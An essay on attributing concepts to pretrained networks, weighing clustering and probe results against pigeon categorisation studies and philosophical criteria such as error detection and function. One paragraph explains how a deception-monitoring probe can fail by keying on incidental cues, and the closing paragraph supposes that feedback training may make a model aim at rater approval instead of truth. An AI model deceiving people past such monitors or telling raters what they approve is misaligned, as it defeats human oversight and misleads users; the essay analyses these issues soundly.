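# Attributing concepts to pretrained neural networks from sorting and probing evidence

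## Concepts, categories and tests that need no words

A concept is a general idea that a thinker can apply to many things. DOG and SAME are examples (capitals distinguish the concept from the word and from the things it applies to). Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts, a description they consider fairly uncontroversial. People disagree about what it takes to have a concept, especially over creatures that cannot tell anyone what they think. Allen and Hauser (1991) used concepts as their example when they examined how researchers studying animal behaviour could use mental terms without anthropomorphism.

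The same question now arises for pretrained neural networks, which are programs that learn a large general task, such as predicting text or matching pictures to captions, before anyone trains them for a particular use. Some of these networks produce fluent language, but it is hard to interpret as evidence that they have concepts. A language model's training text contains many human sentences about dogs, so we would expect it to define "dog" well whether or not it has the concept. This is why there is interest in tests that do not require the network to describe anything.

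When a network trained only on photographs, without captions or labels, processes new photographs, its outputs for dogs tend to cluster together. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, ran tests of this kind on a wide range of image collections. One of them, ImageNet-9, has 4,050 photographs in nine classes, including dogs. The network turned each photograph into a list of 768 numbers, and standard clustering algorithms grouped similar lists without access to the labels. The researchers then measured how well the groups matched the human labels, on a scale where zero is chance and 100% is a perfect match. An image-only network called DINO scored 72% across all nine classes combined. Raw pixels and a network with random weights scored close to zero.

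Some of that agreement depends on the backgrounds of the photographs, though most of it remains when the backgrounds are swapped at random. ImageNet-9 includes altered versions of its photographs in which each object is pasted onto the background of another picture, and Lowe and colleagues clustered these too. Agreement was 73% when the new background came from a picture of the same class, about the same as on the originals, and 61% when it came from a randomly chosen picture.

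To say what this shows about the network and dogs, we need to distinguish the category, the concept and the conception. The category is the set of dogs themselves, which would exist even if nobody had ever thought about it. The concept, in the sense now standard in cognitive science, is a representation in a thinker that refers to those animals. The conception, a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is all the information the thinker uses to recognise dogs and draw conclusions about them, such as the bark, the wet nose, a neighbour's terrier and the belief that dogs descend from wolves. People can share a concept even when their conceptions differ a good deal. Someone who believes that whales are fish is still thinking about whales, which is why the belief is false.

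A sorting test like the one on ImageNet-9 measures how well groups of images match a category. It is also indirect evidence about the information behind the grouping, which is something like a fragment of a conception. It does not show whether the network has a representation that refers to the category, because shapes and textures typical of dogs could produce the same groups without anything in the network standing for dogs.

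Even the category enters only indirectly, through labels that people attached to pictures, and those labels can be wrong. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) describes the "canoe" class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The training pictures for this class show various boats, including canoes, but the validation pictures show only kayaks. A network that distinguished canoes from kayaks perfectly would therefore score worse on this class.

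### Four claims about the same result

Someone might take the dog photographs to show that the network discriminates dogs, categorises them, represents them as a kind, or has the concept DOG. Each claim is stronger than the one before it on most views of concepts.

To discriminate is only to respond differently to different inputs, as a thermostat does with temperatures. People can discriminate between far more things than they have concepts for. In *The Scope of the Conceptual*, Laurence and Margolis (2012) contrast the millions of shades of colour that people can tell apart with the roughly eleven basic colour terms of English. They also report the philosopher Michael Tye's observation that he can see an exact shade of red but could not pick it out again from a paint shop's chart. Networks discriminate easily too, since two photographs of the same dog, taken a second apart, will normally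 yield slightly different numbers.

Categorisation, by contrast, means treating different items alike as members of one group, including items never met before. Categorising dogs, for example, requires grouping a poodle with a mastiff and separating both from a sheep. The clustering results are decent evidence that pretrained networks categorise, and pigeons do something similar in experiments with photographs.

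To say that the network represents dogs as a kind is to say that some internal state stands for dogs, not just for a look that dogs usually have. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out what philosophers commonly require of a representation. The state must carry information about the thing, later processing must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. If a fox triggers the supposed dog state, for example, that should count as a mistake. Groups of photographs show only that the first requirement is met.

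The claim that the network has the concept DOG is the hardest to make precise, because theorists disagree about what else it requires. Some require that the representation combine freely with others, so that whoever can think that dogs bark and that cats sleep can also think that dogs sleep. Some require language. Others hold that sorting new cases is enough, and they treat categorising dogs and having the concept DOG as nearly the same. Laurence and Margolis find no single criterion that is widely agreed, but they do find consensus that the parts of an ordinary adult's conscious beliefs are concepts. When a driver thinks that the left front tyre needs air, LEFT, FRONT and TYRE all qualify. An image network is very different from that driver, so any verdict on whether it has concepts will depend on a contested theory.

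Even if a network lacks the concept DOG, it might still have a simpler one, such as FURRY. Laurence and Margolis make a similar point about a dog looking at a mobile phone. The dog presumably lacks the concept MOBILE PHONE, but its perception might still involve concepts such as SHINY or RECTANGULAR.

### How the networks differ

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers (the colour values of pixels, say, or codes for pieces of words), and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The computation depends on weights, which training adjusts gradually to make the network better at some task. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. An embedding is an activation used as a summary of the input. Similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together in the ordinary geometrical sense,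 but in many more dimensions. DINOv3, a large image-only network from Meta (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025), has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so each photograph is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Fine-tuning, further training on a particular task, moves those points, so a test run afterwards partly measures the effects of the fine-tuning. When Lowe and colleagues fine-tuned image-only networks to name ImageNet's categories, agreement with the labels rose by about 11 points on pictures from ImageNet's own domain and fell by about 6 on images far from that domain, such as textures and microscope slides. These figures exclude one type of network that does badly without fine-tuning.

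Image-only training need not involve categories. In the DINO family, the training program cuts crops from a single photograph, alters their colours, and adjusts the weights so that the crops produce matching outputs. One crop might contain a dog's head and another its hind legs. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) reduced the method to two large crops per photograph. They then labelled each new picture using the ten labelled pictures with the nearest embeddings. Across ImageNet's thousand categories, the labels were right 72.4% of the time, against 80.4% for a network trained with the usual additions. Nothing in the training task marks two different poodles as belonging together, so the closeness of their embeddings is a by-product. This makes image-only networks an unusually clean case, because any grouping they show did not come from words.

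Human categories still influenced DINOv3's training through the choice of pictures. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images. Part of the training set consisted of pictures chosen for their resemblance to existing research datasets, and another part included ImageNet itself, which people had collected category by category, though without its labels. In shorter training runs, a network trained on the raw pool scored 80.1% on a nearest-neighbour test with ImageNet, and one trained on the curated mixture scored 84.6%. The gap was much wider for plant and animal species, at 70.1% against 87.0%. Curation matters a good deal for fine distinctions, but this evidence suggests that the network would group everyday objects fairly well without it.

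Image-text networks, of which CLIP is the best known, train on pictures together with their captions. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) explains that such a network learns to give similar representations to images described with the same words, so the word "dog" helps group pictures of dogs during training. A researcher can then test the network with words, by comparing a new picture with the embedding of a phrase that names the category, or with pictures alone. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* finds that pictures alone generally give better results. A good score on a picture-only test still cannot show that the grouping is independent of language, because captions shaped the embeddings during training. An older type of network trains directly on category labels, so its sorting by those categories is even less surprising.

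Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, using text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then fine-tune them to hold a conversation. A model trained on text alone has never processed a picture of a dog. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a model can do nothing except predict tokens, because the task used to train a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. The same caution applies to an image network trained on crops.

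### Sorting tests and activation probes

Two kinds of evidence bear on the four claims without relying on a network's descriptions. In a sorting test, which is behavioural, the subject groups items, matches them or singles one out, without having to describe the category. A pigeon or a child does the sorting itself. An image-only network only produces embeddings, and the experimenter chooses a measure of distance and a rule for forming groups. Those choices affect the result. Lowe and colleagues found that most of their clustering algorithms worked best after another program had compressed the embeddings into fewer dimensions. They fixed such settings on ImageNet's training pictures and did not retune them for each new collection, which reduces the concern that the tools, rather than the network, produced the groups. Still, "the network groups dogs together" is shorthand for a result that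 the network and the experimenter's software produce together.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, using labelled examples, to predict whether an input belongs to a category. Siméoni and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3's embeddings and got 88.4% on ImageNet and 97.0% on Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds. Two image-text networks, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, both reached 98.7% on Oxford Pets, so captions seem to add little for recognising breeds. They add more when the picture contains writing. On one collection of logos, Perception Encoder scored 93.2% and DINOv3 scored 86.0%.

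A probe learns a category from labels, which the network itself may never have received. This makes the probe weaker evidence about how the network arranges things. For this reason, *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite images, treats nearest-neighbour sorting as the more direct evaluation. It reports that the two methods largely agreed, which is reassuring about the probe. Millière and Buckner stress another problem, which this agreement does not address. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

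A test of a language model can count as non-verbal, even though the prompt consists of words, if the model does not have to define the category or report on its own workings. Millière and Buckner describe this approach for grammar. Researchers give a model the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is", without asking it whether a sentence is grammatical. A sorting test on "poodle", "beagle" and "spanner" can work in the same way, with researchers reading the choice off from probabilities or from distances between embeddings. But such a test is non-verbal only in the answer it requires. The items are still words, and people already did much of the sorting when they used words like "poodle" in the training text, whereas an image network first has to pick out poodles from pixels.

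How much a probe or a sorting test establishes also matters in practice. A developer might want to monitor a model for deception by training a probe on activations from honest and deceptive answers. This assumes that something in the model corresponds to deception. If nothing does, the probe may still score well on examples like those in its training set by detecting an incidental difference between the honest and deceptive answers, such as subject matter or tone. It could then easily miss a lie about something else.

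## The case that sorting new examples is enough

On the least demanding view, a subject has a concept if it can learn a grouping and extend it to new cases. The psychologist Edward Wasserman defends a version of this view in *Conceptualization in pigeons* (2016). He traces it to the behaviourists Keller and Schoenfeld, who wrote in 1950 that "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes" is the essence of concepts. They thought it misleading to say that a subject has a concept, rather than that it behaves conceptually. In Wasserman's example, a child who says "puppy" on seeing dogs but not cats behaves conceptually, and so does a pigeon that pecks at pictures of people but not at other pictures.

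Wasserman adds two conditions. The subject must sort new examples correctly, because one that has learned to sort a dozen cars from a dozen chairs might have memorised the 24 pictures. It must also be able to tell the new pictures from the old ones, since otherwise it may have sorted them correctly only because it didn't notice they were new.

The argument that sorting is enough is about evidence. We find out which concepts a small child has by watching what the child does, and a child who reliably picks out unfamiliar dogs seems to know what dogs are. A critic may want more than this from a pigeon. If the extra requirement affects behaviour, experimenters can test for it in much the same way. If it doesn't, no experiment on behaviour can settle whether the pigeon meets it. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can record every number a network computes as well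 as its behaviour.

### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to detect people in photographs. In *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*, Herrnstein describes showing hungry pigeons about 80 slides in a session, half of them with people in. Pecking a key during a slide with a person sometimes produced food, while pecking during the other slides only delayed the next one. Within a few weeks the pigeons pecked quickly at slides with people and slowly or not at all at the rest. Herrnstein judged them about as accurate as the experimenters, even on new slides. Many of their mistakes were understandable, such as missing people who were far away or partly hidden, or pecking at distant goats and telephone poles, or at cars and bicycles. Herrnstein called the ability conceptual because pigeons see well enough to find the people in most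 of the pictures, so success had to depend on something beyond eyesight.

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable repeated the experiment with trees, water and one particular woman. Four pigeons learned to pick out trees, three learned water and four learned the woman. After about 75 sessions, each group had ten sessions of only new pictures, 800 in all. They estimated the probability that a pigeon would peck faster at a picture from the category than at one from outside it, where 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The averages were 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, about the same as in sessions that mixed old and new pictures.

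Some of these pictures were tricky. The ones without trees included a stalk of celery and a vine climbing a wall, and at least three of the four pigeons classified both correctly. One picture without the woman showed her husband wearing her scarf. Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any feature that all the tree pictures shared and the others lacked. Trees did not have to be green, leafy or upright, and other things could be all three. Evolution might have prepared pigeons to recognise trees, but it can't have prepared them to recognise a particular woman they had never met.

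These pigeons only had to make a yes-or-no choice, whereas people sort things into many categories. Wasserman and his colleagues therefore gave pigeons four keys to peck, one each for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. After training on ten pictures of each, the birds were right 81% of the time on the old pictures and 64% on new ones, where guessing would give 25%. The lower score on new pictures suggests that they had partly memorised the training set. In another experiment, four pigeons saw 2,000 photographs, none of them twice, and were still right about 70% of the time.

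Pigeons sorted new pictures much better when they had trained on more examples of each category. In an experiment described in *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008), three groups of pigeons had the same number of trials but saw one, four or twelve examples per category. The birds that saw one example learned fastest, but they scored only 27% on new pictures, barely above chance. Those that saw four scored 45%, and those that saw twelve scored 62%.

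The pigeons learned only part of this from the rewards. Urcuioli, in *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence*, describes a control in which each picture had a correct key but the keys ignored the categories, so that one flower might go with the top left key and another with the bottom right. Pigeons learned this task too, but more slowly and less accurately. So the pictures of flowers must have been similar to one another for the pigeons before training, and the pigeons learned from the rewards which similarities to act on. In this respect, training a pigeon is rather like training a probe on an image-only network. The labels pick out a grouping, but how easily it extends to new cases depends a lot on how the examples were already arranged.

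### Looks, associations and relations

Comparative psychologists usually distinguish three kinds of concept learning. Zentall and colleagues call a concept perceptual if its members share physical properties, as cats do. It is associative if its members go together because they share an outcome or a use, as a loaf and the word "bread" might. It is relational if it depends on a relation between items, such as sameness, whatever the items are. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* applies this division to neural networks and describes the perceptual kind as the least surprising in animals. For example, a bird will eat a cherry without having tasted that particular cherry before.

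The psychologist Stephen Lea thought perceptual sorting was not enough. In 1984 he tried to define "concept" in behavioural terms by saying what data would show that an animal had one. Urcuioli counts Lea among those who reserve the term "conceptualization" for grouping based on more than appearance. The test is whether an animal that learns something new about some members of a group extends it to the others without further training.

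Pigeons can pass a test of this sort. Suppose a pigeon learns to choose vertical stripes after a red light and horizontal stripes after a green light. Choosing vertical earns food, and choosing horizontal earns the sight of a lit but empty food tray, which is a weak reward because of its past link with food. Separately, the pigeon learns that a circle comes before food and a dot before the empty tray. The experimenter then shows the circle or the dot in place of the red or green light. If the pigeon now groups the circle with the red light, which looks nothing like it, it should choose vertical stripes after the circle without having been taught to. Urcuioli reports that stimuli with the same reward do become interchangeable in this way.

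Lea's criterion is still behavioural, but it requires much more than the tree experiment does. An image-only network that groups poodles with mastiffs may be relying entirely on how they look. Training on captions is closer to the pigeon's shared reward, because a shared description can link pictures that have little else in common. Image-text networks therefore have a better chance of meeting Lea's criterion, though this would be because they were trained on human descriptions.

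### The same standard in machine learning

In 1976 Herrnstein and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats. A probe on DINOv3 can now identify these and much more. Machine-learning researchers generally measure success as the pigeon experimenters did, by holding back some labelled examples during training and counting how many the system then gets right. In machine learning theory, "concept" is a technical term for a rule that separates members from non-members. In that sense, a program that sorts unseen examples correctly has learned the concept, or a good approximation to it, and no further test is needed.

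The philosopher Tim Räz asks for slightly more in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023). He adopts what he calls an undemanding theory, in which having a concept means having certain abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. A network's activation patterns show its grasp of the extension. To grasp the meaning, the network must also represent some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

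Räz thinks networks do learn some of these relations, and his evidence comes from concepts nobody trained them on. In one study, researchers trained a network to label scenes, including airfields and hangars, and found a unit that responded to aeroplanes. In another network, a unit that responded to cars drew on units for windows, wheels and car bodies. Räz argues that if a network uses "aeroplane" to recognise both airfields and hangars, it has learned something about how these concepts are connected, not just which pictures go with which label.

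This is a real advance on sorting, but calling it "inferential" may overstate it. A network can learn that aeroplanes are often found at airfields without treating one as a reason to believe the other. Räz himself does not think accurate prediction settles the matter. Scientific models can predict well while misdescribing what they model, and networks sometimes fail on inputs that humans find easy. He also stresses that any set of examples fits more than one meaning, so the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane.

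### Is the standard too cheap?

Critics of the sorting view think that it gives concepts away too easily. Simple associative learning, which gradually strengthens or weakens links between stimuli and responses, seems able to account for much of what the pigeons do. Soto and Wasserman, in *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition*, built a model in which each picture switches on a small selection from a large pool of abstract elements. Pictures from the same category are more likely to share elements, but no element has to be present in all of them. This gets round the difficulty that Herrnstein and colleagues had in finding a feature common to all trees. After each trial, the link between an active element and the response changes by

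ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where V is the strength of the link, α and β set the speed of learning, λ is the total strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of the links from all the elements now active. The bracket is the error in the animal's prediction. When the prediction is right, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Elements that turn up across a category gain strength from many different pictures and carry the response over to new ones. Soto and Wasserman assigned the elements at random, so the model contains no information about what trees look like, and it still reproduces a wide range of experimental results.

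The model also makes the surprising prediction that pigeons should learn little about what pictures have in common if they have already memorised the right response to each one, because they make no errors. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes a test in which pigeons first learned to give different responses to pictures from the same category, which forced them to remember the pictures individually. The experimenters then dropped half of the trials, so that all the remaining pictures in a category required the same response. The model predicts that these birds should generalise worse to new pictures than birds that had only the later training, and the experiments supported this.

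Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, used an even simpler model with one hidden layer and two adjustable parameters. It closely matched pigeons' learning on four tasks, some of which were designed so that looking for a rule would fail. But the stimuli were striped patterns that varied in width and tilt, so the result doesn't show that a model this small could handle photographs of trees.

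Any accurate classifier would also seem to qualify. A spam filter that catches new junk mail would have the concept SPAM. A thermostat treats many different temperatures alike as too cold, and is excluded only because it never learned to group them. The philosopher Robert Brandom's parrot, which says "red" at red things, would count too. Pigeons would qualify for concepts that it is hard to believe they have, such as TUMOUR. Turner and Wasserman include images of human breast tissue among the things that pigeons can classify, and in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons* every bird learned to sort ultrasound videos of the heart into two categories.

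Defenders can reply that concepts resting on a simple mechanism are still concepts. Explaining how pigeons sort does not show that they lack concepts, just as explaining how neurons work does not show that humans lack them. Turner and Wasserman, whose model is about as deflationary as any, say that most theorists would call the pigeons' performance conceptual. They also find it odd that people celebrate associative learning in artificial intelligence but underrate it in animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out that researchers often treat associative learning as the default explanation, although it needs reasons in its favour like any other hypothesis.

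On this reply, our concepts differ from a pigeon's in degree. We have more of them, extend them further from the original examples, and connect them with many more things. Zentall and colleagues think that the underlying processes are probably similar in people and other animals, at least for perceptual concepts. There is some evidence against this, though. Turner and Wasserman note that people learn to sort striped patterns much faster when they can use a simple rule about the stripes' width or tilt than when they have to combine the two, while pigeons learn both tasks at the same speed. One explanation is that people learn the way pigeons do but also have a separate, rule-based way of learning, which looks more like a difference in kind.

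The reply seems right that a system which generalises well has *some* concept, in a broad sense of the word, but it does much less to show *which* concept. The category the pigeon learned from the tissue slides matches TUMOUR on those slides, but it may equally be a certain texture. Networks also often sort by a proxy, such as the grass behind a cow. More test pictures can rule out particular alternatives, but it is hard to explain on the sorting view what would make one of them the right answer. Herrnstein could call a peck at a distant goat a mistake because he had decided to reward pecks at people. When an image-only network places a fox among the dogs, nobody has made such a decision, and it is unclear on the sorting view why this is a mistake about dogs rather than correct sorting by a slightly wider category.

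## The case for a representation that does work and can be wrong

On a more demanding view than the sorting view, a subject with the concept DOG has an internal state that stands for dogs. The state must guide behaviour in more than one kind of situation, and it must be able to represent things wrongly, so that placing a fox among the dogs counts as a mistake. Sorting is some evidence of such a state, but much simpler mechanisms can produce the same sorting.

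The philosopher Colin Allen has defended versions of this view for decades, at first with the zoologist Marc Hauser. Allen and Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. Someone who knows nothing about cars can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by their shape. (A distributor sends current to the spark plugs in older engines.) This person recognises distributors, but not as distributors, and would probably miss one with an unusual shape. Someone who knows what distributors do could identify the unusual one, and could perhaps reject a part that only looks like a distributor. Allen and Hauser think Herrnstein's pigeons may have been sorting trees the way the novice sorts engine parts. They deny that these experiments establish that pigeons have the concepts TREE or PERSON, but they don't deny that pigeons have concepts.

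### How animals treat their dead

Allen and Hauser chose death as their main example because every species encounters it and many benefit from responding to it. Harvester ants carry dead nestmates out to a refuse pile. The biologist E. O. Wilson described how they identify corpses by the chemicals given off during decay. They also remove scraps of paper treated with an extract of dead ants, and almost anything daubed with oleic acid, including live nestmates. The acid is a good sign of death in an ant's normal surroundings, so it is reasonable to say that ants recognise dead nestmates, but they do not recognise them as dead, because they respond only to the acid.

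People rely on many signs of death and revise them. A missing pulse used to be treated as proof of death, but since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation it has only been evidence. Someone who has mistaken a drugged person for a corpse will check more carefully the next time. Allen and Hauser explain this flexibility by positing a representation of death that is separate from its signs. An animal with such a representation should be able to use information from various senses in a range of situations, and to change what it treats as evidence after being misled.

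They proposed an experiment on each of these abilities. Vervet monkey mothers look towards the distress calls of their own infants, so researchers could record an infant's calls and, if it later died, play one from a hidden speaker. If the mother looked round as usual, that would provide no evidence of a concept. If she began searching, she might believe the infant was nearby, or she might just be startled. No response would be the most interesting result, because searching makes sense for a missing infant but not for a dead one. It would also be the hardest to interpret, because she might not have heard the call.

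In the other experiment, researchers would drug an animal so that it was unconscious and hard to tell from a dead one, and its companions would see it revive. The researchers would later drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions treated both as dead, they would seem not to distinguish death from its signs. The best evidence of a concept of death would be if they became more cautious about treating either drugged animal as dead but still reacted normally when they had seen an animal killed. Allen and Hauser offered these as thought experiments, partly for ethical reasons.

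Ants treat a live nestmate as a corpse if it is daubed with oleic acid, and a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them could be misled in much the same way. ImageNet-9 tests for this by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. DINO kept most of its agreement with the labels on these images, so backgrounds can't have been its only cue. But it could still be recognising dogs by fur texture or muzzle shape, as ants recognise corpses by oleic acid.

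### Noticing one's own mistakes

Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, turned the idea behind the drug experiment into a general proposal. It is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an organism that:

- systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
- can detect some of its own errors in doing so; and
- can learn to discriminate better as a result of detecting them.

Error detection is the most important part of this. Allen argues that an animal can notice a misclassification only by comparing it with an internal standard that represents the world independently of what the animal perceives at that moment. He thinks such a standard deserves to be called a concept. Donald Davidson had argued that nobody can have beliefs without grasping that beliefs can be false, which he thought required language, whereas Allen requires only that the animal correct itself.

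Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, thinks that vervet monkeys meet all three conditions. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young monkeys sometimes call at the wrong things and improve with age, and the group gradually stops responding to a monkey that keeps raising false alarms. This is suggestive, but a young monkey might improve just because adults respond to correct calls and ignore the others, much as food shaped the pigeons' pecking. To meet the condition on error detection, a monkey that gave the eagle call for a stork would have to recognize the mistake for itself. Allen acknowledged that researchers had not yet studied this kind of self-correction thoroughly.

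Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels put more weight on flexibility than on error. Their example in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (2007) is Alex, an African grey parrot that the animal psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained to answer questions in English about the colour, shape and material of objects. Battaglino (2013), in *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje*, puts his accuracy at about 80%. Newen and Bartels set four conditions for having a concept such as RED:

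- The animal represents red in a stable way across different objects.
- It can represent other properties of the same object, such as being square.
- Its response does not depend on the object alone. Alex gave different answers about the same object depending on the question.
- It places red in a small network of related concepts, as one colour among others and as something different from a shape.

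They contrast Alex with Rico, a dog that learned the names of up to 200 objects. Rico could fetch the right toy, but knowing the names of individual objects does not show that he could group them into classes.

Although Alex answered in words, the criteria do not require language. An experimenter could use a lamp to signal whether colour or shape mattered on each trial. But an image-only network has trouble meeting the condition that the response must not depend on the object alone. DINOv3 gives a photograph of a red cube the same embedding whether a researcher is interested in its colour or its shape. Two probes might recover both properties, but the researcher would then be selecting the property by choosing a probe. A language model comes closer to Alex because its answer changes with the property the prompt asks about.

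### Who detects a network's errors?

Pretrained networks clearly meet Allen's condition on discrimination, but whether they detect errors is harder to say. An older type of image network, trained on category labels, might process a photograph of a fox and give its highest score to "dog". The training program compares the scores with the correct label and calculates the size of the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights slightly. After many such steps, the network discriminates foxes from dogs better, and it does so as a result of its errors. But the training program detected those errors, using labels that a person supplied.

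One could reply that the program is part of the learner, since a pigeon also relies on the experimenter to provide or withhold food. The pigeon registers the missing food itself, but if we count the program as part of the learner, the network and the program together do something similar. Even then, the standard of comparison is an external label, and Allen wanted an internal one.

The training of image-only networks penalises only mismatched outputs for crops of the same photograph, so placing a fox among the dogs does not count as an error. Language models are somewhere in between, because their pretraining penalises only wrong predictions of the next token, but a model that confused kittens with puppies would make such predictions fairly often, so training indirectly discourages the confusion.

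Developers usually freeze the weights after training. DINOv3 will then produce the same embedding for the same photograph of a fox every time, and its mistakes won't change it. It therefore fails both the error-detection and learning conditions. The failure to learn should not count for much, since a person with severe amnesia may be unable to learn from yesterday's mistakes and still have the concept DOG. The failure to detect errors is more serious, because someone with amnesia can look again and realise that the animal is a fox, whereas an image network processes the photograph only once.

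Language models can learn from examples in a prompt even when their weights are frozen. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) count this as genuine learning. They cite research suggesting that it works like the weight adjustments made in training, although its effects do not last beyond the prompt. Such learning does more to meet Allen's condition on learning than his condition on error detection. If a user points out that a hyena is not a dog, and the model then sorts an aardwolf correctly, the user detected the error, not the model.

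A better candidate would be a model that puts the hyena with the dogs while reasoning in writing, moves it out of that group a few lines later without being prompted, and then sorts the aardwolf correctly. The standard this model uses to correct itself does seem to lie within the model. But people often correct themselves in the text that models train on, so a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" might be imitation. A fairer test would be based only on the sorting, not the commentary. If the model revises its wrong answers much more often than its right ones, and then does better on similar items, imitating a phrase is not enough to explain the result.

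Psychologists have tried to study self-monitoring in animals without using words. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues describe research on apes, capuchins, macaques, a dolphin, pigeons and rats. In one common design, an animal can decline a difficult trial, and researchers check whether it declines the trials it would have got wrong. But they warn that in some of these tests, simple association can look like uncertainty monitoring. An animal might decline stimuli in the middle of a range, for example, because it has learned that they rarely bring food.

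The same objection applies to networks. Most classifiers produce a score for every category, and a programmer can easily make one abstain whenever its highest score is low. That would look like caution, but it requires no representation of error. Evidence from inside the model may be more useful. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, mention research that points to internal features for a language model's confidence in an answer, or in its knowledge about a person or thing. A model that used such a feature to decide which answers to revise would have only part of what Allen was looking for, because a correct answer can also come with low confidence.

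### Features that do work

Beckmann and Queloz mainly argue that language models have functional analogues of concepts. In research on the inner workings of networks, a feature is usually a direction in the space of possible activations. An activation that lies far along the direction for furriness, say, represents the input as strongly involving fur. Training encourages such features because the same thing appears in the training text under many descriptions, and a model can predict text better if it connects them. One feature for eyes responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to lines of code that draw eyes. Because many kinds of evidence can activate it, this feature resembles the separate representation that Allen and Hauser had in mind and differs greatly from a reliance on oleic acid.

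Beckmann and Queloz accept that a feature can respond reliably to something without representing it, because any system that predicts its data well is likely to contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. They adopt two further conditions from recent work by Yetman and by Williams. The feature must play a causal role in the model's behaviour towards the thing it supposedly represents, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains the model's success. A feature can meet the first condition without the second. For example, if a feature responds to dogs but its only effect is to make answers about dogs slightly longer, it influences the model's behaviour, but the information it carries does not explain why the model gets anything right.

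The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers amplified its feature for the bridge to ten times its normal maximum. This is good evidence that the feature has a causal role, but weaker evidence of exploitation, because the model may use the feature differently in ordinary operation.

Beckmann and Queloz have reasons for using the cautious word "analogue". A model learns only the distinctions that improve its predictions, so it would never distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so didn't help it predict the next token. Many features may not match any human concept. Models also combine features with cruder methods, such as memorised passages and shallow correlations between words. The same model might therefore use something like DOG to answer one question about poodles and a stock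 phrase to answer another. If so, it may be more useful to ask which of the model's answers depend on the concept than whether the model has it.

### Where the standard of error comes from

None of this explains why it would be *wrong* for a dog feature to respond to a fox. Many philosophers explain this kind of error by appealing to function. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene, just as a heart that fails to pump malfunctions.

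Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to networks. They hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. They distinguish this from a link between representations, such as the one CLIP learns between words and pictures. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only the connection to the world matters here, but thinks the problem of how networks could have it remains unsolved.

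Language models get their information about the world indirectly, through text that people wrote in response to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not see this as an obstacle. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

Their strongest case for selection is fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. The model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This training tends to preserve internal states that help produce true answers, so the model acquires the function of getting facts right, and a false answer is a failure by a standard that depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text might be enough in narrow domains. A model trained on records of the board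 game Othello can predict legal moves better if it keeps track of the board. They also think a prompt can set a temporary standard, for example by asking for the numerical codes of colours.

On this account, a state can be wrong even if its owner could never find out. The ants' response to corpses presumably evolved because it removed dead ants, so carrying off a live ant covered in acid is an error, although the ant cannot detect it. Function therefore provides much less than Allen asked for. This would not trouble Coelho Mollo and Millière, who claim only that some internal states are about the world, not that the models understand anything.

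Human raters, however, reward answers that they *believe* to be true, so the model's function might be to produce answers that raters approve of rather than answers that are true. For plain facts about dogs, this hardly matters in practice because the raters are nearly always right. But for the same reason, we can't determine from the training history which of the two functions the model has.

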